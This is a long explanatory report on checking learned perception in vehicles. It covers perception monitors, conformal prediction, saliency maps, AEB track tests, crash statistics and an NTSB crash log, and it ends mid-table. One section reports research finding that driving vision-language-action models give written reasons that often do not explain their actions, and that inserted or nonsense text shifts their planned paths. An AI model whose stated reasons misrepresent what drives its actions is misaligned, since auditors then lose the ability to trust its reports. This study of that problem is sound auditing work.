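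*Stability Control for Real World Testing in Autonomous Racing* (2026) reports that a real racing car drove for about 40 hours on track without a crash or spin, and that its best lap was within a second of a former Formula One driver's. This result shows that a gate can allow very fast driving. It is limited evidence of safety, because a car that crashed once every 13 hours on average would still have about a 5% chance of completing 40 hours without a crash.

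## Experiments on checking a perception network's outputs

A gate that relies on a neural network needs a warning when the network is wrong. Run-time monitors are meant to provide it by checking perception during operation and raising an alarm when its outputs look unreliable. After an error, investigators can examine explanations of the network's output, or the intermediate results behind it, to learn why the network erred. Recent experiments have found serious weaknesses in both kinds of check.

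### What a monitor can check

The simplest monitor raises an alarm when the network's confidence is low. This works only if the confidence scores are calibrated. Engineers can often calibrate them by fitting a curve that converts raw scores into observed success rates. Taylor and colleagues cite a study in which this correction nearly halved the calibration error on artificially foggy street scenes, although the fog still made the bounding boxes less accurate. In another study they cite, a detector missed 58% of the objects in an unfamiliar dataset, while only 13% of the boxes it reported were wrong. Better calibration would help only with the wrong boxes, since missed objects have no scores.

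In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) tested directly whether monitors can catch a detector's misses. They used nuScenes, a set of recorded drives, and a detector that finds objects in lidar data. A monitor had to flag every frame in which the detector missed at least one road user in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide ahead of the car. The detector missed at least one in 15% of the 6,019 test frames. Each monitor's score was the probability that it ranked a random frame with a miss above a random frame without one, so guessing scores 0.5. A monitor that used the detector's highest confidence score got 0.436, which is worse than guessing, probably because crowded scenes contain both more objects to miss and more objects that the detector finds with high confidence.

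Their own monitor, TRIM, instead reads the detector's internal activity. A small second network, trained on frames with known misses, looks for patterns that tend to accompany a miss. It scored 0.686 with one frame and 0.704 with a short sequence of frames. To catch 80% of the frames with a miss, it also had to flag 50% of the frames without one, and to catch 95% it had to flag 76%. The second network needs only 0.16 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, so speed is not the obstacle. A version that predicted misses 1.5 seconds ahead did almost as well as one for the current frame, but this may only be because the detector is still missing the same object a second later.

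**Unfamiliar inputs.** Out-of-distribution detection looks for inputs unlike the training data. For a detector with a fixed list of classes, *Detecting What Matters* (2025) defines the problem as reacting properly to objects outside that list. *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports finding armchairs, fallen branches and yoga mats in lidar scans, whereas two older methods also flagged tree trunks in forests as unknown.

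A monitor that flags unfamiliar scenes can raise alarms about harmless ones and miss familiar dangers. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) tested an older monitor, SelfOracle, on 100 plans that a driving model produced in a simulator built from real drives. SelfOracle compresses and reconstructs each camera picture, then raises an alarm if the reconstruction is poor, which tends to happen with unfamiliar pictures. Human annotators had judged nine of the plans unsafe. SelfOracle flagged three of these and 16 of the 91 safe plans, and a second version of it flagged none of the nine. The test is a little unfair to SelfOracle, because a plan can be unsafe even when the network has perceived everything correctly.

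A monitor can also compare two sensors, or two networks with different designs, and raise an alarm when they disagree. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) combines a comparison of several perception models with a separate check for unfamiliar scenes. Both parts worked in a first evaluation, but it was qualitative and did not test the switch to a fallback. Such a comparison doesn't show which model is right, and it raises no alarm when all the models make the same mistake, such as missing a pedestrian in a dark coat.

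**Plausibility rules.** A person walking at 1.6 metres per second moves 16 centimetres between frames at ten frames per second. If her bounding box jumps three metres from one frame to the next, at least one position is wrong. Rules like this are easy to understand and verify, but they need a detection, so they can reveal that a pedestrian has vanished between frames but not that the network never detected her.

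*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) reports the best figures for a monitor that checks for violations of a written specification. In 100 difficult scenarios, perception failed silently 31 times. The monitor caught 29 of these failures and missed two that the specification did not cover. It raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenarios, so the true false-alarm rate is at most 3.6% per scenario, with 95% confidence. If each scenario represented a minute of driving, a rate of 3.6% would produce about two false alarms an hour.

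Yu and colleagues also tried a simple physical rule, which raises an alarm if another road user is inside the area the car could reach within two seconds. It flagged four of the nine unsafe plans and 33 of the 91 safe ones.

An alarm must also come early enough to act on. *Dual Stress* (2026) describes a monitor for a robot's motion planner, the step after perception. The researchers re-ran 85 simulated collisions with full braking from the moment of the alarm, and this prevented 82 of them. The monitor still met their criterion for useful warnings with sensor delays of 50 and 100 milliseconds. Early braking prevents many collisions whatever triggers it, but the researchers have not yet run a comparison in which the robot brakes equally hard at moments without an alarm.

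### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

Unlike these monitors, conformal prediction provides a guarantee about how often it will be right, by comparing each new output with the network's past errors.

Suppose engineers have measured a network's distance errors for 99 pedestrians and sorted them from smallest to largest. If a new pedestrian comes from the same conditions, the network's error for that pedestrian is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The probability that it is no larger than the 90th measured error is therefore at least 90%. If the 90th error is 8 metres, an estimate of 49 metres gives the set from 41 to 57 metres in the earlier braking example.

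Ries, Sbeyti and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction*, give the general form. For n calibration examples and a permitted error rate α, let q be the error in place ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ of the sorted list. The set C(x) = [f(x) − q, f(x) + q] around the network's estimate f(x) then satisfies

P(y ∈ C(x)) ≥ 1 − α

where y is the true value. The guarantee holds for any network, however bad, because a bad network simply gets wide sets. It does require the calibration and test examples to be exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally probable.

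The 90% is also an average over all pedestrians. If a tenth of them appear at night, the sets could contain the true distance for 93% of pedestrians by day and only 63% at night without violating the guarantee.

Ries and colleagues apply the method to the boxes a detector draws around objects. A box has four coordinates, so they allow each one an error rate of α/4, which keeps the chance of any error at or below α. They also widen or narrow each set according to the network's estimate of its uncertainty. On three driving datasets, including one with a shift in conditions, this gave tighter sets without reducing coverage. The sets do not protect against objects that the detector misses entirely.

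Taylor and colleagues avoid this gap by calibrating the confidence threshold itself, with the share of missed objects as the error. They look for the highest threshold τ that satisfies

n/(n + 1) · R(τ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α

where R(τ) is the average share of objects missed in n calibration images. On real pictures of bad weather, with the same 20% limit as in their night-time tests, one threshold for all weather missed 25% of objects in fog. With a separate threshold for each kind of weather, the rate stayed between 18.8% and 19.4%, at a cost of 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. The car would then have to know which kind of weather it is in, and their camera-based estimators could not reliably pick out fog.

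**Robots that choose their own viewpoint.** A robot's movements can also break exchangeability. When engineers enlarge the obstacle boxes for safety, the robot takes a different route and views obstacles from angles that are not in the calibration data. Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Perceive With Confidence*, solved this by treating whole rooms as the examples. For each calibration room, they calculated how much to enlarge the network's boxes to enclose every obstacle from every sampled viewpoint. The conformal formula then gave a single enlargement for new rooms. Because each calibration room's enlargement covers the worst viewpoint, the guarantee does not depend on the robot's route. The journal version appeared in the *International Journal of Robotics Research* in 2025.

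Guaranteeing that the robot would be safe in 85% of rooms required extending each box by 0.73 metres on every side. This would block many passages if the robot didn't combine its views. It treats a spot as occupied only if the enlarged boxes from every view so far include it, so the blocked area shrinks as the robot moves. In 100 new simulated rooms, the robot hit nothing. A real four-legged robot then crossed a room eight metres square with 30 arrangements of chairs and was safe in 90% of the trials. Calibrating on the average viewpoint instead of the worst one enlarged the boxes by only 2 centimetres, and the robot then mistook occupied space for free space in every trial and hit a chair in half of them.

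This is strong evidence that calibration has to allow for the robot's movements. The evidence for the 85% is weaker, because a robot that was safe in only 80% of rooms would do at least as well in 30 trials about one time in eight. The guarantee also did not strictly cover the real room, because Dixit and colleagues had calibrated the system in simulation, and they assume that obstacles stand still. To promise the much lower rate of at most one unsafe room in 100,000, they would need at least 99,999 calibration rooms, because with fewer the formula gives an infinite enlargement.

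**Shifts in place and behaviour.** A change in manoeuvre can affect the reliability of motion predictions more than a change of city. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) uses the nuScenes driving dataset to test prediction sets, which are regions meant to contain a vehicle's future position. The error that the sets must cover barely changed between Boston and Singapore, from 23.9 to 23.7 metres. But sets calibrated on straight driving contained the true position for only 66.9% of turning vehicles, against a target of 90%. A version that allowed for the shift restored average coverage to 90.5%.

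A shift can also make the sets too cautious. In *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026), sets calibrated on slow traffic had 99.8% coverage on fast traffic. The paper presents this as evidence of robustness, but the result depends on the direction of the shift. Fast vehicles follow straighter paths and are easier to predict, so sets calibrated on fast traffic would probably fail on slow traffic. A developer can't tell from the formula whether a new condition will make the errors larger or smaller.

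### Rare errors and frequent alarms

Even a monitor with a very low false-alarm rate can produce mostly false alarms, because dangerous errors are rare. At ten frames a second, a car processes 36,000 frames an hour. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% per frame then gives 36 false alarms an hour, or 3,600 in 100 hours. If one dangerous error lasting ten frames occurs in those 100 hours and the monitor flags nine of those frames, only about 0.25% of all alarms are true.

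| False alarms per frame | False alarms per hour | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 36 | 0.25% |
| 0.01% | 3.6 | 2.4% |
| 0.001% | 0.36 | 20% |
| 0.0001% | 0.036 | 71% |

At its 80% setting, TRIM would raise about 18,000 false alarms an hour at this frame rate, too many for a car to brake for. The comparison is somewhat harsh, because TRIM is designed to detect any miss in the corridor, not only dangerous ones.

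If the monitor waited for five alarms in a row, it would still catch about 89% of the ten-frame errors. False alarms would almost never produce five in a row if they were independent from frame to frame. But five frames take about half a second, in which a car at 20 m/s travels 10 metres, and by then half the error has passed.

However, errors in successive frames are not independent, as the earlier case of the crouching worker shows. If false alarms come in bursts of ten frames, the original 36 an hour become 3.6 bursts an hour, and every burst passes the five-frame test. In 100 hours, the car would respond to 360 false bursts and at most one real error, so only about one response in 400 would be justified, roughly the same share as before. The monitor's misses may also cluster. "90% of frames" could mean that it catches nine errors out of ten in every frame and misses the tenth entirely.

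The response to an alarm therefore has to do little harm when the alarm is false. A car can slow down slightly, or save the pictures around each alarm for later training, as the Connected Dependability Cage does with unfamiliar scenes. An alarm can justify hard braking only if independent evidence supports it, or if the monitor's false-alarm rate is thousands of times lower than those in the nuScenes and simulator tests.

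### Saliency maps

After an error, the base rate no longer matters, because the investigator knows which frames to examine. A saliency map marks the regions of an image that supposedly influenced the network most. If the network labelled a pedestrian as a post, the map might highlight her dark coat or a real post beside her. The map is useful only if it is faithful, meaning it marks the regions the network actually used.

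Early tests cast doubt on some saliency methods. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) recounts how Adebayo and others changed networks' learned parameters and found that some methods were insensitive to the change. If a map stays the same after a network loses what it learned, the map cannot explain what the network learned. Hooker and others removed the parts of images that the maps rated most important, retrained the networks and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing random parts. Several methods did little better than random.

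A common test covers the highlighted regions step by step and records how quickly the network's confidence falls. But the confidence may fall only because a picture with grey squares in it looks unlike anything in the training data. Results also change with the size of the squares and what fills them. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) checked three such measures by gradually randomising an explanation, which ought to lower its score, and found that only one passed.

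How convincing a map looks is a poor guide to whether it shows what the network used. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) compares two kinds of map on 200 images of hands. One marked the fingers tightly, while the other spread over the whole hand and beyond. The network's confidence fell by 97% on average when it was given only the tightly marked region. It was using the whole hand, so the broader map was more accurate.

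The maps may be least reliable for pedestrians whom the network barely detects, and these are the cases where investigators need them most. *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift* (2026) tested one detector on two sets of street recordings. The measured faithfulness of its explanations rose with the strength of the detection, with rank correlations of 0.70 to 0.82. Part of this may come from the measure, since a confidence of 0.3 can fall less than one of 0.9. But faithfulness also differed between the two datasets for detections of similar strength, so a map that passed its tests in one city might mislead an investigator in another.

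An investigator can still use a map to form a hypothesis and then test it on the network. If the coat seems to have caused the wrong label, she can change the coat's colour in the recorded picture and run the network again.

### Object lists and written reasons in driving models

In earlier examples, the braking car's control software uses a separate list of objects. An end-to-end model instead turns camera pictures directly into a planned path. It may also produce a list of objects or, in a vision-language-action model, a written reason such as "slow down for the pedestrian". *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) explains that the written reason may not help an auditor, because in some designs the text and the path both come from the same visual features and the path does not depend on the text. The text can then sound plausible without explaining how the model chose the path.

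Researchers can test whether a driving model's text affects its planned path by changing the text and leaving the pictures alone. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this in *VLADriveBench*, using the model ORION in the CARLA simulator. ORION writes a scene description, a list of important objects and a driving instruction. Inserting text that had accompanied braking when the road was empty shortened the planned path by 0.44 metres on average. The same text with its words shuffled into nonsense had practically the same effect, and a string that only repeated the word "depicts" had almost twice the effect. At many steps, changing the object list and the instruction made no difference, while changing the generic scene description did. An investigator would therefore probably learn nothing about why the car braked from ORION's object list.

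Of the three models tested, ORION also had the best agreement between stated and actual changes of speed, so agreement alone is weak evidence that the text controls the car.

Nguyen and colleagues got a different result for Alpamayo 1.5, an openly available model from NVIDIA. When they repeatedly inserted text about a car ahead when the road was empty, the simulated vehicle was 20 metres behind its normal position after 5.9 seconds. Text about accelerating lengthened its planned path. The meaning of the text clearly mattered. However, CARLA's simulated images differ from the real ones in Alpamayo's training data, which probably made the model rely less on its cameras, so they treat the size of the effect as an upper bound.

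The effect was smaller with real pictures. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, rewrote the reasons given by four models and compared the resulting change in path with that from blanking the cameras. Changing the meaning had the largest effect on Alpamayo 1.5, where reversing the stated decision had 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras. The paths of AutoVLA and ORION changed more when the text was missing or replaced with filler than when its meaning changed. Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, found that replacing Alpamayo 1.5's reasons had no effect on its path, but they tested only one scene.

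Together, the tests suggest that Alpamayo 1.5 uses its text mainly when the pictures give little guidance. This may be good for safety, since a car should not drive into a visible pedestrian just because its text describes an empty road. But it also makes the text less useful to an auditor, because the text is not the main cause of the car's path.

Manalu and colleagues also erased the object that a model had named as its reason, such as a stopped truck, and ran the model again. The new text never mentioned the missing object, so the text depended on the pictures. But the new path did not always match the manoeuvre that the new text described.

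They also tested whether unedited plans went in the stated direction. AutoVLA's did in 187 of 202 scenes, but Alpamayo 1.5's did in only 71 of 155, no better than chance. The test may understate how often Alpamayo's plans matched the stated direction, because they judged direction by the side on which the path ended, and Yu and colleagues show how a bend in the road can distort this measure. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, the stated plan was to nudge left on a road that curved right. The path ended 6.6 metres to the right of the car's original heading, but within its lane the car had moved from right of centre to left of centre, as stated.

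Yu and colleagues' annotators took the lanes into account and found better agreement. They first examined 150 of Alpamayo 1.5's reasons and judged 50 unreliable, mostly because the text described something the pictures did not support. They judged 61 of 75 reasons for keeping to a lane reliable, but only 16 of 42 reasons for changing lanes. The path matched the text for 74 of the 100 reliable reasons.

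A mismatch can serve as an alarm, since seven of the 26 mismatched plans were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 matching ones. Yu and colleagues built a monitor that gives a language model the text, the path and the path's position relative to the lane, and asks whether they agree. It flagged seven of the nine unsafe plans, more than SelfOracle or the two-second rule. It also flagged between 18 and 38 of the 91 safe plans, depending on the language model. At ten plans a second, even the lower rate would produce about two false alarms every second. The test also left out the 50 unreliable reasons, which people had removed by hand but a car would have to detect automatically.

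Training a model to make its text and actions agree does not show an auditor whether the text explains the actions. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish reasoning that improves driving from reasoning that reflects how the model chose its action. They compared 200 outputs from Alpamayo models before and after further training by reinforcement learning. The paths often improved even when the written reasoning stayed the same or got worse. They also prove that if the action follows from the text, each step of the text must be consistent with the next and with the action. The converse is false, because a model can write a consistent explanation while computing the action in some other way. Consistency checks can therefore expose some false explanations, but to confirm a true one, an auditor has to change the text or the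 images and observe what the model does.

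## Track tests and crash records of automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) is the most widespread gate that forces an action based on learned perception. If the software expects a collision and the driver does not respond, it applies the brakes. Because ordinary cars already have AEB, researchers can study it both by driving those cars at dummies on a track and by counting their crashes on the road.

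The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, reports in *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) that 20 manufacturers have kept a 2016 pledge to fit AEB to at least 95% of their light vehicles. The pledge set a low standard. A car qualifies if it slows from 25 to 15 mph before hitting the target, though many current models do far better.

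### From detection to full braking

The software first detects an obstacle, usually with a camera and often with radar too, and estimates its distance d and the closing speed v. If the closing speed stays constant, the time to collision is d/v. As this time shrinks, the system warns the driver, then typically brakes partially, and finally brakes as hard as it can. The warning comes first because a needless warning does less harm than a needless emergency stop.

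The American motoring association AAA measured when cars warned their drivers and when they braked in *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025). In night tests at 40 km/h, a Toyota Camry warned its driver when a dummy crossing the road was on average 22.3 metres ahead, or 2.0 seconds from collision. It began braking at 13.0 metres, with 1.2 seconds left, and stopped 1.4 to 2.1 metres short of the dummy. Its average deceleration was about 5 m/s², roughly half the peak, which is consistent with partial braking followed by full braking.

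Once the brakes act, a car with speed v and deceleration a needs v²/(2a) metres to stop. It can therefore stop before hitting a stationary obstacle only if the brakes act while the time to collision is at least v/(2a). At a deceleration of 9 m/s², this is 0.6 seconds at 40 km/h, 0.9 seconds at 60 km/h and 1.1 seconds at 72 km/h.

Automatic emergency braking would have difficulty at the higher speeds even with a perfect detector. A pedestrian who walks at 5 km/h and would be hit by the middle of the car is still 1.5 metres from its centre line 1.1 seconds before impact. If the car is 1.8 metres wide, she is then 0.6 metres outside its path and may be about to stop at the kerb. The software must either brake for people who are not yet in the car's path or sometimes brake too late.

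Braking earlier reduces misses, but the car then also brakes for more people who would have stopped. Accepting lower-confidence detections involves a similar tradeoff, and because real emergencies are rare, most of the extra interventions would be false alarms.

### Track tests by day and night

AAA tested four cars at 40 km/h with an adult dummy that walked across the road. At night the cars used low beams, and there were no street lights. The dummy wore either its standard clothing or the fluorescent, reflective shirt and trousers of a road worker. The table shows how many of five runs ended without contact.

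| Car | Day, standard | Day, high-visibility | Night, standard | Night, high-visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 Honda Accord | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 2025 Toyota Camry | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2025 Chevrolet Malibu | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| 2025 Tesla Model 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| All (of 20) | 18 | 19 | 12 | 13 |

In AAA's 2019 tests, earlier versions of the same four models hit the dummy in all 16 night runs without giving a warning or braking. The improvement to 12 successes in 20 runs is therefore real, but the 60% average does not describe any of the four cars well.

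The Tesla's daytime score overstates how well its AEB worked. AAA's drivers lifted off the accelerator within half a second of the warning, as a typical driver might, but did not brake. In the five daytime runs with standard clothing, the Tesla never applied its automatic brakes. It slowed only through regenerative braking, at no more than 0.2 g, and would have needed about 31 metres to stop. The warnings came at 24 to 27 metres, so in the three runs without contact, the dummy must have moved out of the car's path while the car was still moving. In the other two, the car hit the dummy at about 26 km/h.

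In one night run, the Malibu began braking 8.8 metres from the dummy but still hit it at 35 km/h. In the next run, it began braking at almost the same distance and stopped with 1.2 metres to spare. The software may have lost track of the dummy in the first run and released the brakes. AAA recorded the car's motion but not the network's outputs, so the test cannot show whether a perception error or a fault in the braking logic caused the collision.

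High-visibility clothing made little difference overall, but the Accord responded in three of five night runs without it and in none with it. With so few runs, that could be chance. An earlier IIHS test of another Honda, described in *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), makes the effect more believable. IIHS drove three 2023 models at a crossing dummy at 25 mph in the dark, with and without crosswalk lighting. The table gives the average speed reduction with low beams for two of them.

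| Clothing | Honda CR-V, unlit | Honda CR-V, 20 lux | Mazda CX-5, unlit | Mazda CX-5, 20 lux |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0% | 39% | 30% | 84% |
| White | 0% | 62% | 38% | 32% |
| Reflective jacket | 0% | 0% | 53% | 62% |
| Reflective strips on limbs | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The strips sit on the limbs and joints because their movement helps human drivers quickly recognise a person walking. Neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed at all for the dummy wearing them. The third car, a Subaru Forester, avoided the dummy in every run but one. IIHS does not know why the other two failed.

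The CR-V had earlier earned IIHS's second-highest rating for night-time pedestrian braking. The dummies in that test always wear black shirts and blue trousers. A good rating is therefore much weaker evidence of how a car brakes for pedestrians in general than of how it brakes with the tested clothing, speed and lighting.

When IIHS (2026) tested cargo vans and heavy pickups, several had more trouble with a child in daylight than with an adult at night. In some runs, the system detected the child at a distance but lost track of the child as the vehicle got closer. IIHS suspects that the tall bonnet can block a short person from the view of the sensors, which sit near the rear-view mirror. Some vehicles also did worse at the slowest test speed than at higher speeds, so testers cannot assume that a system that works at high speed will also work at low speed.

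Standard scenarios can also overstate how well car-to-car braking works. Automotive Fleet's *AAA Testing Finds Gaps in Intersection AEB Crash Prevention* (2026) describes four 2026 models that avoided collisions in the standard intersection tests, but three of them crashed when another vehicle turned into their path.

Nearly every run in these tests also contains a real target, so a car that braked at every shadow would score very well. The tests can therefore measure misses but not the rate of false alarms in ordinary driving.

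### Rear-end crashes

Crash records cover clothing, weather and drivers that track tests leave out. The largest study, *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance*, comes from a partnership between carmakers and the regulator NHTSA. The non-profit MITRE, which ran the study, matched manufacturers' equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police reports on 21.2 million crashes. Automotive Dive's *AEB tech has led to fewer rear-end crashes* reports that the data covered 168 models and 16 states, and that the analysis included about 2.1 million crashes.

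MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* reports that cars with AEB ran into the vehicle ahead 49% less often. The reduction grew from 46% for model years 2015–2017 to 52% for 2021–2023. An IIHS study of pickups used a different measure and found 43% fewer rear-end crashes per registered vehicle per year in 25 states from 2017 to 2020, according to F&I Magazine's *Automatic Brakes Cut Crashes, Studies Say*. The two results agree well enough to leave little doubt that AEB prevents many rear-end crashes.

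The exact figure is less certain, because cars with and without AEB differ in other ways. Buyers who chose AEB when it was optional may have been more careful drivers, and newer cars may have better headlights and brakes. Statisticians can adjust for a driver's age or the weather, but not for caution, which police reports don't record. Equipment records also list only what a car had when it left the factory, not whether AEB was on at the time of a crash. Uber, for example, had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking in its test car in Tempe.

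Police data also lack mileage, which makes crash rates hard to compute. Researchers often instead compare the number of crashes that AEB should prevent with the number it should not affect, a method called quasi-induced exposure. Suppose cars without AEB hit the vehicle ahead 1,000 times and are hit from behind 1,000 times, while cars with AEB hit the vehicle ahead 500 times and are hit from behind 1,000 times. The ratio of the first type of crash to the second falls from 1 to 0.5, so the estimated reduction is 50%.

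This method can hide the harm from false alarms when it uses being hit from behind as the comparison. If needless braking by AEB caused 50 more cars in the second group to be hit from behind, that group's ratio would be 500/1,050, and these extra crashes would raise the estimated reduction to 52%. False alarms probably have a much smaller effect than this, but researchers have to count collisions from behind separately to find out.

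### Crashes with pedestrians

The benefit for pedestrians is smaller. MITRE's study found that cars with pedestrian AEB had 9% fewer frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles. MITRE calls this its first statistically significant measurement of that benefit. Earlier IIHS research found a 27% reduction in pedestrian crashes of all severities, but a negligible effect on dark roads.

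The gap may exist partly because MITRE's category includes cyclists and people on scooters or in wheelchairs, whom a system designed for walking adults may miss. The two studies also cover different vehicles and years. Neither figure suggests that pedestrian AEB works as well as rear-end AEB.

The weak effect in darkness matters more than either average. According to state data cited by AAA, 7,318 pedestrians died in American traffic in 2023, about 77% of them at night. If AEB prevented a third of the daytime deaths and none at night, total deaths would fall by only about 8%. This estimate is somewhat pessimistic because some night-time deaths occur on lit streets, but a 27% reduction in crashes need not mean an equal reduction in deaths.

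Counting crashes can also understate the benefit of automatic braking. In one night run, AAA's Malibu slowed from 40 to 11 km/h before it hit the dummy. On a street, police might still record such an impact as a pedestrian crash, although the pedestrian would be more likely to survive it than one at 40 km/h.

Comparing national deaths before and after AEB became common would be a worse way to measure AEB's effect than comparing equipped and unequipped cars. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) puts American road deaths in 2024 at 39,254, over 21% above the 2011 low. That increase can't be attributed to the spread of AEB over those years, because driving habits, vehicle sizes and the amount of traffic also changed, and many cars still lack the system.

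### The American rule

In 2024, NHTSA issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127, which requires much more than the voluntary pledge. According to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026), a car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph and must detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. It must also brake automatically at up to 90 mph when it is about to hit a vehicle, and at up to 45 mph when it is about to hit a pedestrian. NHTSA estimates that the standard would prevent at least 360 deaths and over 24,000 injuries a year.

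In one of the pedestrian tests, an adult dummy crosses the road in front of a car traveling at up to 60 km/h. The test is run in daylight, in darkness with low beams, and in darkness with high beams, and the car must not touch the dummy. Stopping from 60 km/h takes 2.25 times the distance needed from 40 km/h, the speed at which the four cars AAA tested succeeded in 12 of 20 runs at night. In another test, a child dummy runs out from behind parked cars in daylight.

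NHTSA's rule also includes a test for false activation. The car drives at 80 km/h over a steel plate on the road, and then between two parked cars. The automatic brakes must add less than 0.25 g of deceleration in both cases. The steel plate is a sensible choice because it can return a strong radar echo. But the test covers very few of the situations a car meets in a year, so a system that brakes for shadows could still pass.

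Carmakers objected to the rule from the start. Their trade association said it would "endlessly – and unnecessarily – frustrate drivers" and challenged it in court in January 2025. The court put the case on hold the next month while the government reviewed the rule, and the case was still on hold as of April 2026.

The deadline for large manufacturers is still 1 September 2029. On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving it to 1 September 2031 and giving small manufacturers until September 2032. The announcement is headed *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, but the extension is not final. The public has 60 days from the proposal's publication to comment.

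NHTSA argues that the technology has improved less than it expected. In its preliminary tests, 2025 models had trouble avoiding contact consistently at high speed and in low light. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety calls the delay unnecessary, pointing out that about 90% of new cars already have some form of AEB and that the industry had over five years to prepare.

The 90% figure is weak evidence that manufacturers can meet the standard, since a car can have AEB and still fail to respond to a pedestrian at night. The Camry and the Forester are better evidence for the advocates, because they show that reliable night-time braking at 40 km/h is possible in ordinary cars. It is harder to say whether manufacturers can achieve it at 60 km/h without many more false alarms. NHTSA is asking for data on this, including how often systems brake without cause and how dangerous that is.

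### Unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas

NHTSA's longest public investigation of needless braking concerned Tesla's 2021 and 2022 Model 3 and Model Y. Drivers reported that the cars slowed suddenly on clear roads, which many called "phantom braking". The agency opened the investigation, PE22002, in February 2022 and closed it on 29 June 2026. In the closing document, NHTSA (2026) describes the problem as "separate and distinct" from AEB. It occurred only while the driver was using adaptive cruise control, Autopilot or Full Self-Driving, Tesla's driver-assistance features. However, a lower AEB threshold would cause more errors of the same kind, in which the car brakes for an obstacle that is not there.

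Complaints to NHTSA grew from 99 at the end of 2021 to 314 by 16 February 2022, when the investigation opened, and eventually reached 1,182. With reports to Tesla included and duplicates removed, NHTSA counted about 25,900, or roughly one for every 27 cars. The number received then fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026.

Drivers typically said that the car was travelling at motorway speed and slowed by 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds. Many described sunny weather and shadows on the road. Some of Tesla's data matched the timing of its mid-2021 change from radar and cameras to cameras alone. In February and March 2022, Tesla released two software updates that addressed the unexpected braking.

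The updates probably helped, but complaint counts are not enough to measure by how much. NHTSA notes that complaints rose around public events, including a recall, the opening of the investigation and press coverage. If all its yearly figures count complaints to the agency, about 800 of the 1,182 arrived between when the investigation opened and the end of 2023. During that period the updates would have reduced incidents while the publicity encouraged more drivers to report them. Later, some owners may have got used to the behaviour or stopped reporting it.

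NHTSA closed the case because it found a "low demonstrated hazard" and identified no collisions or injuries. The cars stayed in their lanes and did not stop completely, and drivers usually overrode the braking by pressing the accelerator. The gap to the following vehicle did not shrink enough to cause a collision. By a rough calculation, if a car loses 15 mph over two seconds, a follower who does not react gets about 7 metres closer in that time, which is dangerous only for someone already driving very close behind.

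The 25,900 reports include no known collisions, which is good evidence that this kind of braking rarely caused serious harm. By comparison, four of the 376 reports behind Hyundai's recall involved rear-end crashes. Still, a crash caused by phantom braking might never be included in the reports, because police and insurers usually blame the driver behind. NHTSA also states that closing the case is not a finding that no safety defect exists.

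The result does not apply to AEB, which brakes harder and may stop the car completely. A driver also has less time to override a 1 g emergency stop than gradual slowing, and the driver behind has less time to react.

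## Crash investigations that read the system's records

AAA could not tell why its Malibu hit a dummy at night, because it had recorded only the car's motion. In two crashes on public roads where an automated car hit a pedestrian, investigators also had the car's log of its perception software's output in the seconds before impact.

### Tempe, March 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a test car killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own automated driving system. An operator employed by Uber sat behind the wheel to supervise. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

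Uber's software labelled each object it detected as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and the usual goal of objects with that label, which for a vehicle was to continue along its lane. Two design choices turned out to matter. The software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever its label changed, and it treated anything labelled "other" as stationary.

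| Seconds before impact | Car's speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (from radar) | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (from lidar, as are all later labels) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
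| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

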